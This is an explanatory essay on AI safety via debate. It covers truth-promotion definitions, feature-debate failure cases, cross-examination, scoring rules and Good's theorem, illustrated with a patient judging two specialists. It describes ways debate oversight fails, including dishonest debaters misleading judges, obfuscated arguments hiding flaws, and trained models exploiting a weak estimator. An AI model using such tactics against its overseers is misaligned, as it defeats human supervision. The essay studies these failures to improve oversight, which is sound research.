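# When to act on the verdict of a debate: truth-seeking and truth-telling

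## What a judged debate is, and two ways to ask whether it worked

A judged debate is an exchange in which two parties argue for competing answers to a question before a judge who knows less about it than they do. Courts have long relied on something like it. Since 2018, researchers in AI safety have studied it as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly, and most of the mathematics and experiments come from that research. Whether or not AI is involved, the practical question is whether someone who has listened to both sides and been convinced should act on that conclusion.

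Suppose a patient must choose between an operation and a course of drugs. She has read a little and leans slightly towards the operation. Two specialists then debate the choice for her, one arguing for each treatment, and by the end she feels sure that the drugs are better. She is the judge of this debate, and her verdict, the answer she favours when it ends, is "the drugs". Her credence in a claim is how probable she thinks it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If her credence that the drugs are better was 0.45 before the debate and 0.95 after it, then 0.45 is her prior and 0.95 is her posterior.

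A posterior of 0.95 means she is very sure, but she can still be wrong. How far her confidence can be relied on depends on her calibration, which is how closely the confidence she states matches how often she is right. If she is well calibrated, about 95 of every 100 claims she holds at 0.95 are true. If only 70 are, her confidence is a poor reason to start treatment. Measuring her calibration takes a long record of her verdicts on questions whose answers later became known, and patients rarely have one.

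Experimenters also need a baseline for debate, usually consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, true or false, without an opponent. The patient, for example, would hear only the specialist who favors the drugs. If patients chose just as well after consultancy as after a debate, the opponent would not be improving their choices.

### The 2018 proposal

Research on AI debate started with *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which addresses how to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge. People can show a system how to do some tasks. For others, they can only rate the result. For example, nobody can demonstrate a backflip in the body of an odd-shaped simulated robot, but anyone can see whether one went well. On harder tasks, people cannot even rate an answer, because its flaw is too subtle for them to spot. The paper proposes training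 a second system to point out the flaw.

Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge picks the winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever one system gains the other loses, and training rewards winning. Each system picks its own answer, both may pick the same one, and neither is assigned to fool the judge. After training, the systems can stop once they have stated their answers, because the debates were meant to teach them which answers survive argument. The patient, by contrast, hears one debate and has to decide based on it.

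The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this claim as empirical, so it may hold in one setting and fail in another. If it holds, they hope that both systems will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge hears this single line of argument, not a full list of considerations about either place. Strong debaters are supposed to steer that line to the point that decides the choice. Along the way, the judge's opinion may change repeatedly, from Bali after Bob's answer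 to Alaska after the passport objection, then back to Bali. The debate therefore ends only when one debater resigns, no longer believing that another statement could change the judge's mind. If it ended as soon as the judge felt able to decide, the judge might miss an objection that would reverse the decision.

They support the method's power with a theorem from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory a computation needs. The theorem concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory (one that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size), however long it takes. For any such problem, there is a judge capable only of fast calculations before whom a debate between two perfect players will produce the right answer. With no opponent, the same kind of judge can handle only problems whose correct answers come with a proof that is quick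 to check.

A debate about how many primes there are below a million shows how an opponent helps the judge. Alice states a total, then gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of those counts must be false too, and Bob names it. They split that half again and repeat the process. After about twenty rounds they are arguing over one number, and the judge can test whether it is prime. She only has to add, subtract and run that one test, without counting the primes herself.

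The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues (2018) call their complexity arguments "analogies only". *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relaxes the assumption about computing power with protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. Neither result covers a human judge. Irving and colleagues worry about human judges because people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They also worry that a debate that follows one line of argument may rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not.

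### Truth-telling and truth-seeking

Truth-telling and truth-seeking are easy to confuse. Truth-telling is about whether the debaters argue for the answer that is true, or that they believe is true. Truth-seeking is about whether the debate brings the judge to the truth, or closer to it. The hope in 2018 was that a single game would secure both, although either can occur without the other.

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) distinguish an honest system, which says only what it believes, from a truthful one, which says only what is true. The patient's two specialists may both be honest, each recommending the treatment she would choose for herself, but one of them is still mistaken. If the mistaken one is the better speaker, the patient gets the wrong treatment even though the debate was sincere. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard for AI, partly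 because it doesn't require anyone to establish what a system believes. Most debate experiments also judge debaters by whether their answers are true. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* objects that these experiments count defending a wrong answer as lying, although a lie also requires the speaker to believe that the answer is wrong.

Holding debaters to true statements does not guarantee a true verdict either. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a toy model in which the world is a long list of features and the only permitted move is to reveal the real value of one of them. One of their hard questions can be put in the patient's terms, with invented numbers. A drug suits her only if twenty conditions all hold. They do all hold, but as far as she knows each is a coin flip. Each specialist may report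 ten test results. The drug's defender reports ten of the conditions, all met. Her opponent reports ten accurate results that have no bearing on the matter. The patient's credence that the drug suits her rises from about one in a million to about one in a thousand, and so her verdict is that it does not suit her. She heard only true statements and reached a false conclusion. (The model's judge takes each result at face value and ignores the fact that debaters choose what to reveal. A shrewder patient might wonder why the opponent never named a condition that failed.)

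Something similar happens when language models are the judges. In *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, the judge could pick a statement and have an oracle, a source of checked answers, confirm or deny it. Sometimes the judge picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and, when the oracle confirmed it, concluded that the dishonest side had the better argument. This accounted for about 80% of the regressions with the smaller of two judge models. The larger model was less prone to this mistake, so the problem may be partly due to weak judges rather than debate itself.

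The 2018 paper's own experiment shows the reverse case, in which one debater lies and the judge still does better than without a debate. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels. The debaters were two programs that saw the whole image and searched for the strongest moves. One argued for the correct digit, the other was assigned to argue for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. With random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, partly because the judge then had to compare only two digits. A fairer comparison is the version in which the judge chose among all ten digits and any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar. The honest debater won 74.4% of the time in that version, which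 is still a clear improvement. However, neither debater could fake a pixel, and few patients have that protection against false evidence.

### Kovařík's two stories

Kovařík and Carey evaluate a debate by the accuracy of its answer. They call a debate truth-promoting when optimal play always yields the true answer, or one within a stated error. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, commented on the paper online in 2019 and found this definition strange. He would instead ask whether the judge's beliefs were more accurate at the end of the debate than at the beginning.

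Vojtěch Kovařík replied with two scenarios. In the first, which he had in mind when he wrote the definition and himself called a "straw" scenario, he is unsure of the best answer. He may hold some belief, but on reflection he gives it little credence and would not act on it. He runs the debate, becomes fully convinced that its outcome is correct, and acts. In the second, which he also considered valid, someone starts with a belief, updates it in light of the debate, and wants to know how much the debate helped. Kovařík guessed that the better way to look at it depends on the application.

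The two measures can give opposite results for the same debate. The patient with twenty conditions ended with a false verdict, so her debate failed badly by Kovařík's measure. By Shah's it helped, because her credence in the truth rose a thousandfold. A patient who starts out 0.9 sure of the better treatment and ends up 0.6 sure of it still reaches the right verdict, but the debate has made her beliefs worse.

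Shah brought up a case from the paper in which the answer depends on whether the number of conditions met is odd or even. As long as one condition remains unknown, the judge can do no better than 0.5, which is where she began. Kovařík and Carey count 0.5 as a wrong answer. Shah thought it was fine because the debate had neither helped nor hurt the judge, and it hadn't misled her. He seems right, at least for the patient, who knows that she doesn't know the answer and won't book anything on even odds.

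The case gets much worse if the judge instead expects nearly every condition to fail, when in fact they all hold. Each new result then reverses her opinion, and each time she is almost certain of her new view because she expects no more surprises. She is fully convinced, as in Kovařík's first story, but which side convinces her depends on who speaks last. Shah answered that a judge with sound expectations would rarely be in so surprising a world. Kovařík agreed, but pointed out that a judge with mistaken expectations could have the same problem in an ordinary one. Shah replied that any scheme for aligning AI has to assume that people get some things right.

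Shah's main criticism was that the toy model doesn't let debaters challenge each other, which is the feature that gave the 2018 game its power. If they could, the drug's defender would ask her opponent to name one condition that fails, the patient would check that one, and the defender would win in a single step. Kovařík accepted that his examples disappear once challenges are allowed. He still expected other formats to have their own hard cases, since some claim will probably always take more explaining than the judge and the format allow.

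Neither yardstick helps the patient when she has to decide, because both require someone who already knows the right answer. She can observe only the debate and her own conviction, so she needs a reason to think that debates of this kind are reliable with judges like her. People disagree about what that reason has to be. One view is that the verdict must be correct, or nearly so, whatever she believed beforehand. Another asks only that she end up better informed than she was. A third requires that honesty be the debaters' best strategy. Whether it is depends on how the judge awards the win, a problem Abram Demski (2020) raised in *How should AI debate be judged?* Others say that the certainty she needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so a credence high enough for a week of tablets may be too low for an operation. Sceptics hold that skilled arguers can make a false answer convincing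 too, so her conviction should count for little.

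## The view that the verdict itself must be true

The wrong treatment does a patient the same harm whether she leaned towards it before the debate or against it, because the outcome depends on the drugs and her illness. This is the main reason to judge a debate by its verdict alone, and it is strongest when the earlier opinion was worth little. In Kovařík's first story, he would not have acted on his initial belief. Because a nearly worthless belief is easy to improve on, learning that the debate improved on his tells him very little about whether to act now.

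The people who act on a verdict are often not the people who reached it. A laboratory that trains an AI system on the verdicts of many debates, as in the 2018 proposal, needs those verdicts to be right, because the system will learn whatever answers they reward. The laboratory has no use for what each judge believed beforehand.

Recent theoretical work keeps to this standard. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) accept a debate format for a yes-or-no question only if the honest side can force the correct outcome whatever the other side says. Their definition does not include the judge's prior. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) likewise looks for formats that solve problems correctly with few human judgements.

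### The debate game

Kovařík and Carey turned the standard into mathematics by describing a debate as a game with seven steps.

1. Chance picks a world, w, from a probability distribution π. A world is one complete way things might be, so for the patient it includes every relevant fact about her body and both treatments. The debaters see w and the question, q.
2. The debaters choose their answers at the same moment. They may choose the same one.
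3. They take turns making arguments until the debate meets its stopping condition. The question, answers and arguments together form the dialogue, t.
4. The judge makes a single check, which reveals something about w but usually not everything. Someone asking where to eat might compare two menus.
5. The debaters receive payoffs between −1 and 1, which depend on the dialogue and the result of the check. One debater's gain is always the other's loss.
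6. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the verdict, written o(t, w). A coin toss settles ties.
7. The distance between the verdict and the true answer is the debate error, written τ. If only one answer is right, τ is 0 for that answer and 1 for any other. For the restaurant, τ could measure how dissatisfied the diner would be.

The debaters are the players in this game, and the judge's habits of judgement are part of its rules, along with the language the debaters may use and when they must stop. A designer can change many of these rules, but not what is true in the world.

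Since both debaters see everything and want opposite things, each can work out how the argument over any pair of answers would end if both played their best. Each then picks the answer that will do best with the judge. Whether that answer is also true depends on the question and the rules, and Kovařík and Carey try to find out when it is.

### Three definitions of truth promotion

Their definitions all refer to equilibria of the game, written σ, and to a permitted error, ε.

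- A debate is ε-truth promoting in a world w if τ(q, o(t, w), w) ≤ ε for every equilibrium σ and every dialogue t that σ can produce in w. In other words, as long as the debaters play optimally, the verdict in that world is never further than ε from the truth.
- It is ε-truth promoting, with no world named, if the same holds in every world that π treats as possible.
- It is ε-truth promoting in expectation if E[τ(q, o(t, w), w)] ≤ ε for every equilibrium σ, where E is the average over worlds drawn from π and dialogues drawn from σ. Here the verdict may be far off in some worlds, provided that the average error stays small.

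When ε is 0, the debate is simply "truth-promoting".

Suppose debates about treatment reach the right verdict for 99 of every 100 patients and the wrong one for the other. These debates are 0.01-truth promoting in expectation, but they fail the every-world definition for any ε below 1. A patient who doesn't know which of the hundred she is faces a 1% risk, so the average describes her position well, but only if π is right about how common each kind of patient is. If nobody can vouch for π, the every-world definition is safer to rely on, though far fewer debates will meet it.

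If a debate has several equilibria, all three definitions use the worst one. In earlier work, Kovařík used a less strict measure, the chance that a random equilibrium gives the true answer. He preferred it to counting how often the true answer beats a random rival, because a true answer might win 99.9% of its debates while some false answer wins an even larger share. Debaters looking for the best answer to defend could then settle on the false one.

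At the optimistic end, *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) uses a hypothetical "epistemic planner" who steers the debaters to the equilibrium most conducive to truth. This is a reasonable way to study what debate could achieve at its best, but the patient has no such planner, so the resulting figure is an upper bound for her.

### Feature debate and its length

To prove results about particular questions, Kovařík and Carey used the toy model they call feature debate, in which each argument reveals one real fact about the world. Every fact, or feature, is a number between 0 and 1, and so is the true answer, written f(w). For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no. The judge can check any one feature. They leave out lies about features, reasoning that the opponent would point out a lie, the judge would check it, and the liar would be penalized.

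In a debate of N rounds, each side makes N arguments. The judge then forms a final belief, which is the average of f over all the worlds that fit what she has heard. Each debater's payoff is the distance of his opponent's answer from that belief minus the distance of his own. If the answers were 0.9 and 0.2 and the judge ends at 0.7, the debater who said 0.9 is off by 0.2 and his opponent is off by 0.5, so the first debater gains 0.3. Because the payoff depends on the judge's final belief and not on the truth, the debaters try to match that belief, and they will give true answers only if her final belief will be true.

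The judge will reach a true verdict if the debate is long enough. When the answer depends on at most N facts, either debater can reveal all of them alone in N rounds, and the judge then knows the answer exactly. A debater who answers truthfully can therefore always secure at least a tie, and one who answers falsely can expect the opponent to reveal the facts. So a debate of N rounds is truth-promoting.

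The guarantee fails once the answer depends on N + 1 facts. The error can then reach 1 in the worst world, and for some questions it averages 1/2. The debaters still have 2N arguments between them, enough to present N + 1 facts, but only one of them wants all the facts revealed.

### Three questions that defeat a short debate

The patient whose drug works only if twenty conditions all hold faces one of the hard questions, a conjunction. Conjunctions are unfair to the defender, who must establish every condition, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. If each condition independently has a 1/2 chance of holding and the defender has reported N of the K conditions, the patient's credence that the drug works is (1/2)^(K − N). With one condition missing, her credence is 1/2, so she is undecided but has not been deceived.

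Kovařík and Carey change the prior so that a single missing fact produces the maximum error. They let each feature take any value from 0 to 1 and count a condition as met only if its value is exactly 1. A value of exactly 1 has probability zero, so the judge is certain that the answer is no until she has seen that every condition is met. The patient would be in much the same position if she considered the one unreported condition practically impossible.

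Their next question is whether the number of conditions that hold is odd or even, a function called exclusive-or. With five conditions, each a coin flip, and a debate of four rounds, either debater can keep the judge at 1/2 by talking about something else. The best answer for both debaters is therefore 1/2. The truth is always 0 or 1, so the error is 1/2 in every world, although this looks less bad when compared with the judge's prior. For the conjunction, the error is large only in rare worlds. Twenty coin flips all come up heads about once in a million tries, so the average error is tiny even though the worst error is close to 1.

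The odd-or-even question becomes dangerous when the judge expects the conditions to fail. Suppose the patient gives each of the five conditions a 1% chance of holding, but all five hold, so the true answer is "odd". Her credence in "odd" starts at 0.05. As the debaters reveal the conditions one by one, it moves to 0.96, 0.03, 0.98, 0.01 and finally 1. After four conditions she is 99% sure of the wrong answer, surer than she has been at any earlier point. The specialist arguing for "odd" has only four turns, so can't reveal all five conditions alone. If the specialist arguing for "even" speaks last, he can always leave the patient at least 95% sure that he is right, either by revealing one more condition or by changing the subject.

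She puts the probability of such a world at one in ten billion. It counts in full under the every-world definition but barely affects the average.

The remaining construction involves distraction. Suppose the patient has a rare trait that would normally make the drug dangerous, along with an equally rare one that cancels the danger. Both are so unlikely that the judge hasn't considered either, and together they don't change the right choice. When the drug's opponent reveals the dangerous trait, the judge's credence in the drug drops to almost nothing, and the defender must spend a turn revealing the other. The opponent can do this once for every such pair. Kovařík and Carey also describe a stronger version in which answering one objection takes several facts. If each objection takes one turn to raise and three to answer, four objections require twelve replies, and a defender with ten turns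 loses even though every objection has an answer, because the judge runs out of patience and goes with her first impression.

Distraction is consistent with the result about length, because the traits and their remedies are among the facts on which the answer depends. But it can be hard to say in advance how long a debate should be, because a question that seems to depend on four facts may depend on twenty once someone looks for reasons to object.

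### When the evidence simply adds up

Short debates do better when each argument counts for or against an answer by itself. Kovařík and Carey compare this to weighing the pros and cons of a car. Formally, the pieces of evidence are independent given the true state of affairs, and it is convenient to combine them in log-odds.

Odds of 4 to 1 mean that the claim is four times as likely to be true as false, which is a credence of 0.8. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns each doubling of the odds into one unit, so odds of 4 to 1 become +2, even odds become 0, and odds of 1 to 2 become −1. The judge can then take account of new evidence by simple addition. A test result that is eight times as likely if the drugs are better than if the operation is better adds 3, and one that is four times as likely if the operation is better subtracts 2.

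Suppose the patient starts at −1, a credence of one third that the drugs are better. Four results favour the drugs, with strengths 3, 2, 1 and 1. Three favour the operation, with strengths 2, 1 and 1. If the debate might be cut short, each specialist does best by using the strongest results first, so the debate goes as follows.

| Rounds | Total for the drugs | Total for the operation | Log-odds | Credence in the drugs |
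|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | +1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | +1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | +2 | 0.80 |

In the fourth round, the operation's defender has run out of useful results and mentions something irrelevant. The debate has then reached the true answer, 0.80. If it had stopped after two rounds, the error would have been 0.13. In log-odds, the gap between the verdict and the truth is always the difference between what the two sides have left unsaid. After two rounds, the drugs' side has 2 units left and the operation's side has 1. Speaking last brings no advantage, because the evidence adds up to the same total in any order. Each debater has only one best answer, which is the credence at which the judge will finish.

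The "true" answer here is the credence that all the evidence together would justify. A credence of 0.80 leaves a one-in-five chance that the operation is better, so a debate can fully meet this definition and still lead to the patient getting the worse treatment.

Independence doesn't make every short debate safe, either. Let the patient start at even odds, with two results for the drugs worth 2 units each and twenty for the operation worth a quarter of a unit each. After two rounds she stands at +3.5, a credence of 0.92 in the drugs. All the evidence together comes to −1, a credence of one third. Only in the seventeenth round would she begin to favour the operation. When one side has a few striking points and the other has many modest ones, stopping early helps the side with the striking points. (If both sides lead with their best evidence, the strength of their latest points does at least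 limit how much each later one can add, which is useful in deciding when to stop.)

Kovařík and Carey found another favourable case, in which everyone knows in advance that some features of the world matter less than others. Each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before it, and each argument reveals one more binary digit of one feature. A debater can then work through the digits in order of importance, whatever the opponent does. They prove that if the answer can vary by at most 1 across all worlds, the error is below 0.19 after 10 rounds and below 0.006 after 55. The judge therefore gets close to the truth long before she knows everything. However, few of the questions people debate come with their considerations ranked like this.

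### What the definition takes for granted

These results all assume that debaters play optimally, but real debaters may not, even after training under rules that reward it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two small language models for a form of debate in which a prover splits a claim into smaller claims and an estimator assigns each a probability. The prover then picks the claim where it predicts the estimator's error is largest, and the process repeats until it reaches a claim that a stronger model can check. In theory, this game rewards honest play. In the experiment, which used questions about long reading passages, the models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or fell into play that conveyed no information.

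Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and they deny that the models' size explains everything. Their result shows that the right payoffs don't guarantee the right behaviour. But both models had only about a billion parameters, far fewer than the systems people hope to supervise by debate, so we can infer little about how strong debaters would play.

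The results also assume that the judge's prior is correct. Kovařík and Carey warn that if the judge is biased, the failures they found in worst-case worlds might become the norm.

A third assumption, that the judge takes each fact at face value, makes debate look worse than it needs to. The drug's opponent has seen all the test results and wants to win, so a suspicious patient should take ten irrelevant results in a row as a sign that none of the twenty conditions failed, and her credence should end up near 1. The same reasoning works for the odd-or-even question when only one fact is missing. If a side has turns to spare and won't reveal that fact, it would presumably make that side lose. But the judge can reason this way only if she is right about what the debaters know and how competent they are.

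Suspicion helps a judge less when nobody can check what the debaters say. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) analyses a judge who responds optimally to two competing debaters whose messages are unrestricted. It concludes that she makes as many errors as she would without a debate. Each side says whatever helps it most, so the messages carry no information about which side is right, and she may as well ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Like Kovařík and Carey's definitions, the result is about the worst equilibrium, so it doesn't rule out a better one. It still shows how much feature debate's success depends on its ban on false facts.

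### Letting debaters challenge each other

Shah's objection to the toy model, that its debaters can't challenge each other, applies to all three constructions. In the game proposed in 2018, a debater can make a broad claim and the opponent can challenge any part of it. Kovařík and Carey give their own example when discussing the model's limits. Two debaters disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can inspect only one pixel. One points to a brown patch and calls it the dog's ear. The other replies that it is a collar on a white cat. They narrow the dispute until it concerns the colour of a particular pixel, which the judge then inspects.

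Asking the opponent to name a failed condition in the conjunction may seem too much like a new question, so Shah also suggested repeatedly halving the disputed set, as Alice and Bob did when counting primes. With 1,024 conditions, the debaters reach a single disputed one after ten splits, and the judge checks it. Halving settles the odd-or-even question too, since debaters who disagree about the whole must disagree about one of its parts. To counter distraction, the honest debater makes one broad claim, that every dangerous trait has its remedy, and challenges the opponent to pick an exception. She then has to answer only that objection.

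A judge in feature debate learns only from the facts she hears. Shah thought this reduced the problems debate can solve from the complexity class PSPACE to P, the class a computer can solve quickly without debaters. When debaters can challenge each other, a short exchange can stand in for an enormous tree of arguments and replies. The judge sees one branch, and the debaters' choices along the way account for the others.

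Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since worked out how little such a judge needs to read. In their method, called cross-examination, Alice writes down every step of a calculation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge looks up that step and checks it against its two input values. If the calculation takes s elementary steps, she reads at most log₂(s) + 3 binary digits. Checking that 1,024 conditions all hold takes 1,023 such steps, so 13 digits are enough, whereas feature debate would need 1,024 rounds to guarantee the right answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that no format can do much better, since the judge must read at least log₂(n) digits if the answer depends on n facts.

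This is a convincing answer to the three constructions, which Kovařík meant only as simple illustrations of problems he expected in debates generally. It is a weaker answer for the patient, because the proof gives the debaters unlimited ability and covers questions for which everyone knows exactly how the answer follows from the facts. There is no such agreed method for choosing between an operation and a course of drugs. Two specialists can disagree about how much a side effect matters without either having miscalculated at any step.

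Challenges also work only if the honest debater can tell which part of the opposing case is false. Guan and Hou describe a problem that Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, raised in 2020, in which a dishonest debater splits a claim so that the flaw is extremely hard to find. In such an obfuscated argument, the honest debater may know that something is wrong but not know which half to attack.

Kovařík's remaining worry is that some true claims need more explaining than the judge and format allow. Shah had already partly conceded this. Halving also runs out of rounds when there are enough conditions, and some questions may not split into parts at all. In such cases, Shah hoped the judge would hear something like "This debate isn't long enough to give evidence one way or the other".

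If debates reliably showed when a question was too long for them, a patient could act on the verdicts she got and look elsewhere when she got none. But Kovařík saw that a losing debater would like to claim that the question is too hard to explain. The judge would need some way to accept that claim when it is true without letting it succeed every time.

How the debaters are rewarded for an unresolved debate also matters. Kovařík and Carey's model allows a judge to set aside a debate that she finds suspicious or uninformative, but does not specify the debaters' reward in that case. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* compares two possibilities. If the debate counts as a draw when the judge is confused, a debater who sees a flaw in the opponent's answer still gains by pointing it out. If both debaters lose instead, the one who points out the flaw risks confusing the judge and losing, so both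 may prefer to leave her with a clear, comfortable and false verdict.

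## The view that the judge must end better informed than before

A patient who thinks the operation and the drugs are equally likely to be the better treatment, and still thinks so after an hour's debate, has lost time, but nobody has misled her. Shah's defence of such debates leads to a different standard from Kovařík and Carey's. Under Shah's, a debate succeeds to the extent that the judge knows more at the end than at the start.

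Measuring from where the judge began is useful in practice. Suppose 95 of every 100 patients already lean towards the treatment that suits them, and debates never change anyone's mind. The verdicts are then right 95% of the time, but the debates haven't helped. On a harder question, debates might raise the share of patients who choose correctly from 50% to 65%, which is an improvement even though the verdicts are right less often than in the first case. Anyone deciding whether to pay for debates, or which format to use, needs to separate what the debates contributed from what the judges already knew.

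One way to do this, which Kovařík and Carey credit to the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, is to see how much a discussion changes people's ability to pass an exam. Exam marks usually show only whether an answer is right, but someone about to act on a verdict also needs to know how far to trust her own confidence, and forecasters have a better tool for that.

### Measuring the gain

A scoring rule assigns a number to a stated credence once the answer is known. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it is (p − x)², where p is the credence in "yes" and x is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Lower scores are better. Someone who is certain and right scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong scores 1, and someone who says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the answer.

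The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get their best expected score by stating the credence they really hold. Plain distance from the truth lacks this property. A judge who is right 75% of the time and says 0.75 is on average 0.375 away from the truth, but if she says 1 instead, her average distance falls to 0.25. Grading her by distance would teach her to exaggerate. (Debate error is also a distance. That is fine for comparing a verdict with the truth, but it would be a bad way to train judges.)

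The improvement from a debate is the judge's expected score before it minus her expected score after it. Suppose she moves from 0.5 to 0.9 and is right with frequency q in cases like this. Her expected score after the debate is

q(1 − 0.9)² + (1 − q)(0.9)² = 0.81 − 0.8q,

which is below 0.25 only if q is above 0.7.

| How often she is right at 0.9 | Score had she stayed at 0.5 | Score at 0.9 | Score had she stated the true frequency |
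|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The break-even figure of 70% is halfway between 0.5 and 0.9, and the break-even point for any two credences is likewise their midpoint. If q is the share of such conclusions that are true, the expected Brier score for a credence p is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², so a change of mind improves the score exactly when the new credence is closer to q than the old one was. The patient who went from 0.45 to 0.95 is therefore more confident but no better informed than before her debate if only 70 of every 100 such conclusions are true.

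Suppose a judge's confidence rises from 0.5 before a debate to 0.9 after it, and judges like her are right 75% of the time at that level. Her expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.21 (lower is better), but she is still overconfident. If she is a patient considering an operation that makes sense only for someone at least 80% sure of needing it, she would have declined before the debate. Now she accepts, although that record justifies only 0.75 confidence. The debate can improve her score while worsening her decision because the Brier score is in effect an average over every threshold from 0 to 1 at which a person might act, and she faces only one of them.

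Two people who agree that a debate should leave its judge better informed can still disagree about whether it did, if they use different scoring rules. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach the credence the judge gave to the right answer. A credence of 0.5 scores 1, and lower is again better. Suppose a judge moves from 0.5 to 0.99 and is right 80% of the time. Her average Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.20, but her average logarithmic score worsens from 1 to 1.34, because that rule penalizes near-certainty in a false answer far more heavily. The logarithmic rule seems the safer choice when a confident mistake would be disastrous.

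Better scores and worse calibration also occur together in practice. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a preliminary study of language models working alone, describes two ways of training a model to forecast events. Training on example answers made the model's calibration worse, but its forecasts improved overall because it became better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Reinforcement learning with the Brier score as the reward improved both. Before any such training, the models had Brier scores between 0.20 and 0.27, where lower is better and answering 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. A human crowd scored 0.15.

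### Ten conditions and two rounds

The two standards already conflicted in the example of the drug that suits the patient only if every condition holds. In a smaller version, there are ten independent conditions, each with a probability of 1/2, and all ten in fact hold. The debate has two rounds. The drug's defender reports two of the conditions, the opponent reports nothing relevant, and the patient's credence that the drug is suitable rises from 1/1024 to 1/256.

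The judge's credence in the truth has quadrupled, which is the kind of improvement Shah looks for, but her error has only fallen from 0.999 to 0.996. She would turn the drug down both before and after the debate.

How much the debate helped depends on the scoring rule. Her Brier score falls by only 0.006, from 0.998 to 0.992. Her logarithmic score falls from 10 to 8, which matches the common-sense description that she needed ten facts and now needs eight. If the debate continued, each further fact would take 1 off the logarithmic score, whereas the tenth fact alone would take 0.25 off the Brier score. Under either rule, her score would improve with every fact, but she would still favour the wrong answer until she had heard nine of the ten. Progress therefore justifies continuing such a debate but not yet acting on its verdict.

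### Good's theorem

A patient might think that listening can't hurt, since she can always disregard what she hears. The statistician I. J. Good proved a version of this in 1967. If evidence is free, and a person updates on it by Bayes' rule and then takes whichever action looks best, she cannot expect to do worse by looking at it before she decides.

Free evidence cannot worsen the patient's prospects. Suppose her credence in the drugs is 0.45 and all she cares about is getting the better treatment. If she decides now, she chooses the operation and has a 0.55 chance of being right. Now suppose she can first have a free test that points to the better treatment 80% of the time, whichever it is. The test will point to the drugs with probability 0.47, and her credence in them will then rise to 0.77, so she will switch. Otherwise her credence in them will fall to 0.17, and she will stay with the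 operation. Either way she follows the test, so her chance of being right is 0.80. If the test were right only 52% of the time, no result would change her choice, and her chance would remain 0.55.

In symbols, let e be the evidence she might see, a an action and U its value to her. Then

Σ P(e) · maxₐ E[U(a) | e] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a)].

On the left, she picks the best action for each piece of evidence, while on the right she picks one action for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because she could always choose the right-hand action whatever she saw.

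The theorem also covers scores, because stating a credence is an action and its score is a payoff. A perfect Bayesian can therefore never expect a free debate to leave her worse informed, as measured by any proper scoring rule. In a babbling equilibrium, where the debaters can say anything and the judge learns nothing, she ends as well informed as she began. She may still be unlucky in a particular case, as the patient is when the test points the wrong way. The result also applies only to free debates, and an hour with two specialists is not quite free.

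The proof also requires her to condition on everything she has learned, including how each fact reached her. "This result favours the drugs" and "the drugs' defender chose to show me this result" are different pieces of evidence. The judge in feature debate ignores that difference, so Good's guarantee doesn't apply to her.

In an invented example, there are twenty test results, each of which favours the drugs with probability 0.6 if the drugs are better and 0.4 if the operation is. An adviser who wants the patient to take the drugs shows her three favourable results. He could find three almost every time, whichever treatment was better, so she has learned practically nothing and should keep her probability that the drugs are better at 0.45. If she takes the results at face value, each one multiplies her odds by 1.5, and she ends up at 0.73. She then chooses the drugs in nearly every case,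 so this free and accurate evidence lowers her chance of being right from 0.55 to about 0.45 and worsens her expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.33.

That was a consultancy. An opponent who shows her three results for the operation brings her back to 0.45. This is a good argument for having an opponent, but he has only undone the harm. When the two sides have different kinds of evidence, he may fail to do even that. The patient who heard two striking results for the drugs, but few of the many modest ones for the operation, reached 0.92 when all the evidence justified one third. Relative to that evidence, her expected Brier score was 0.57, compared with 0.25 if she had heard no debate.

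So an ideal judge meets the improvement standard almost automatically, but it is hard for an ordinary judge to meet. Whether a debate leaves the judge better informed depends partly on the debaters, but also heavily on whether she allows for their motives.

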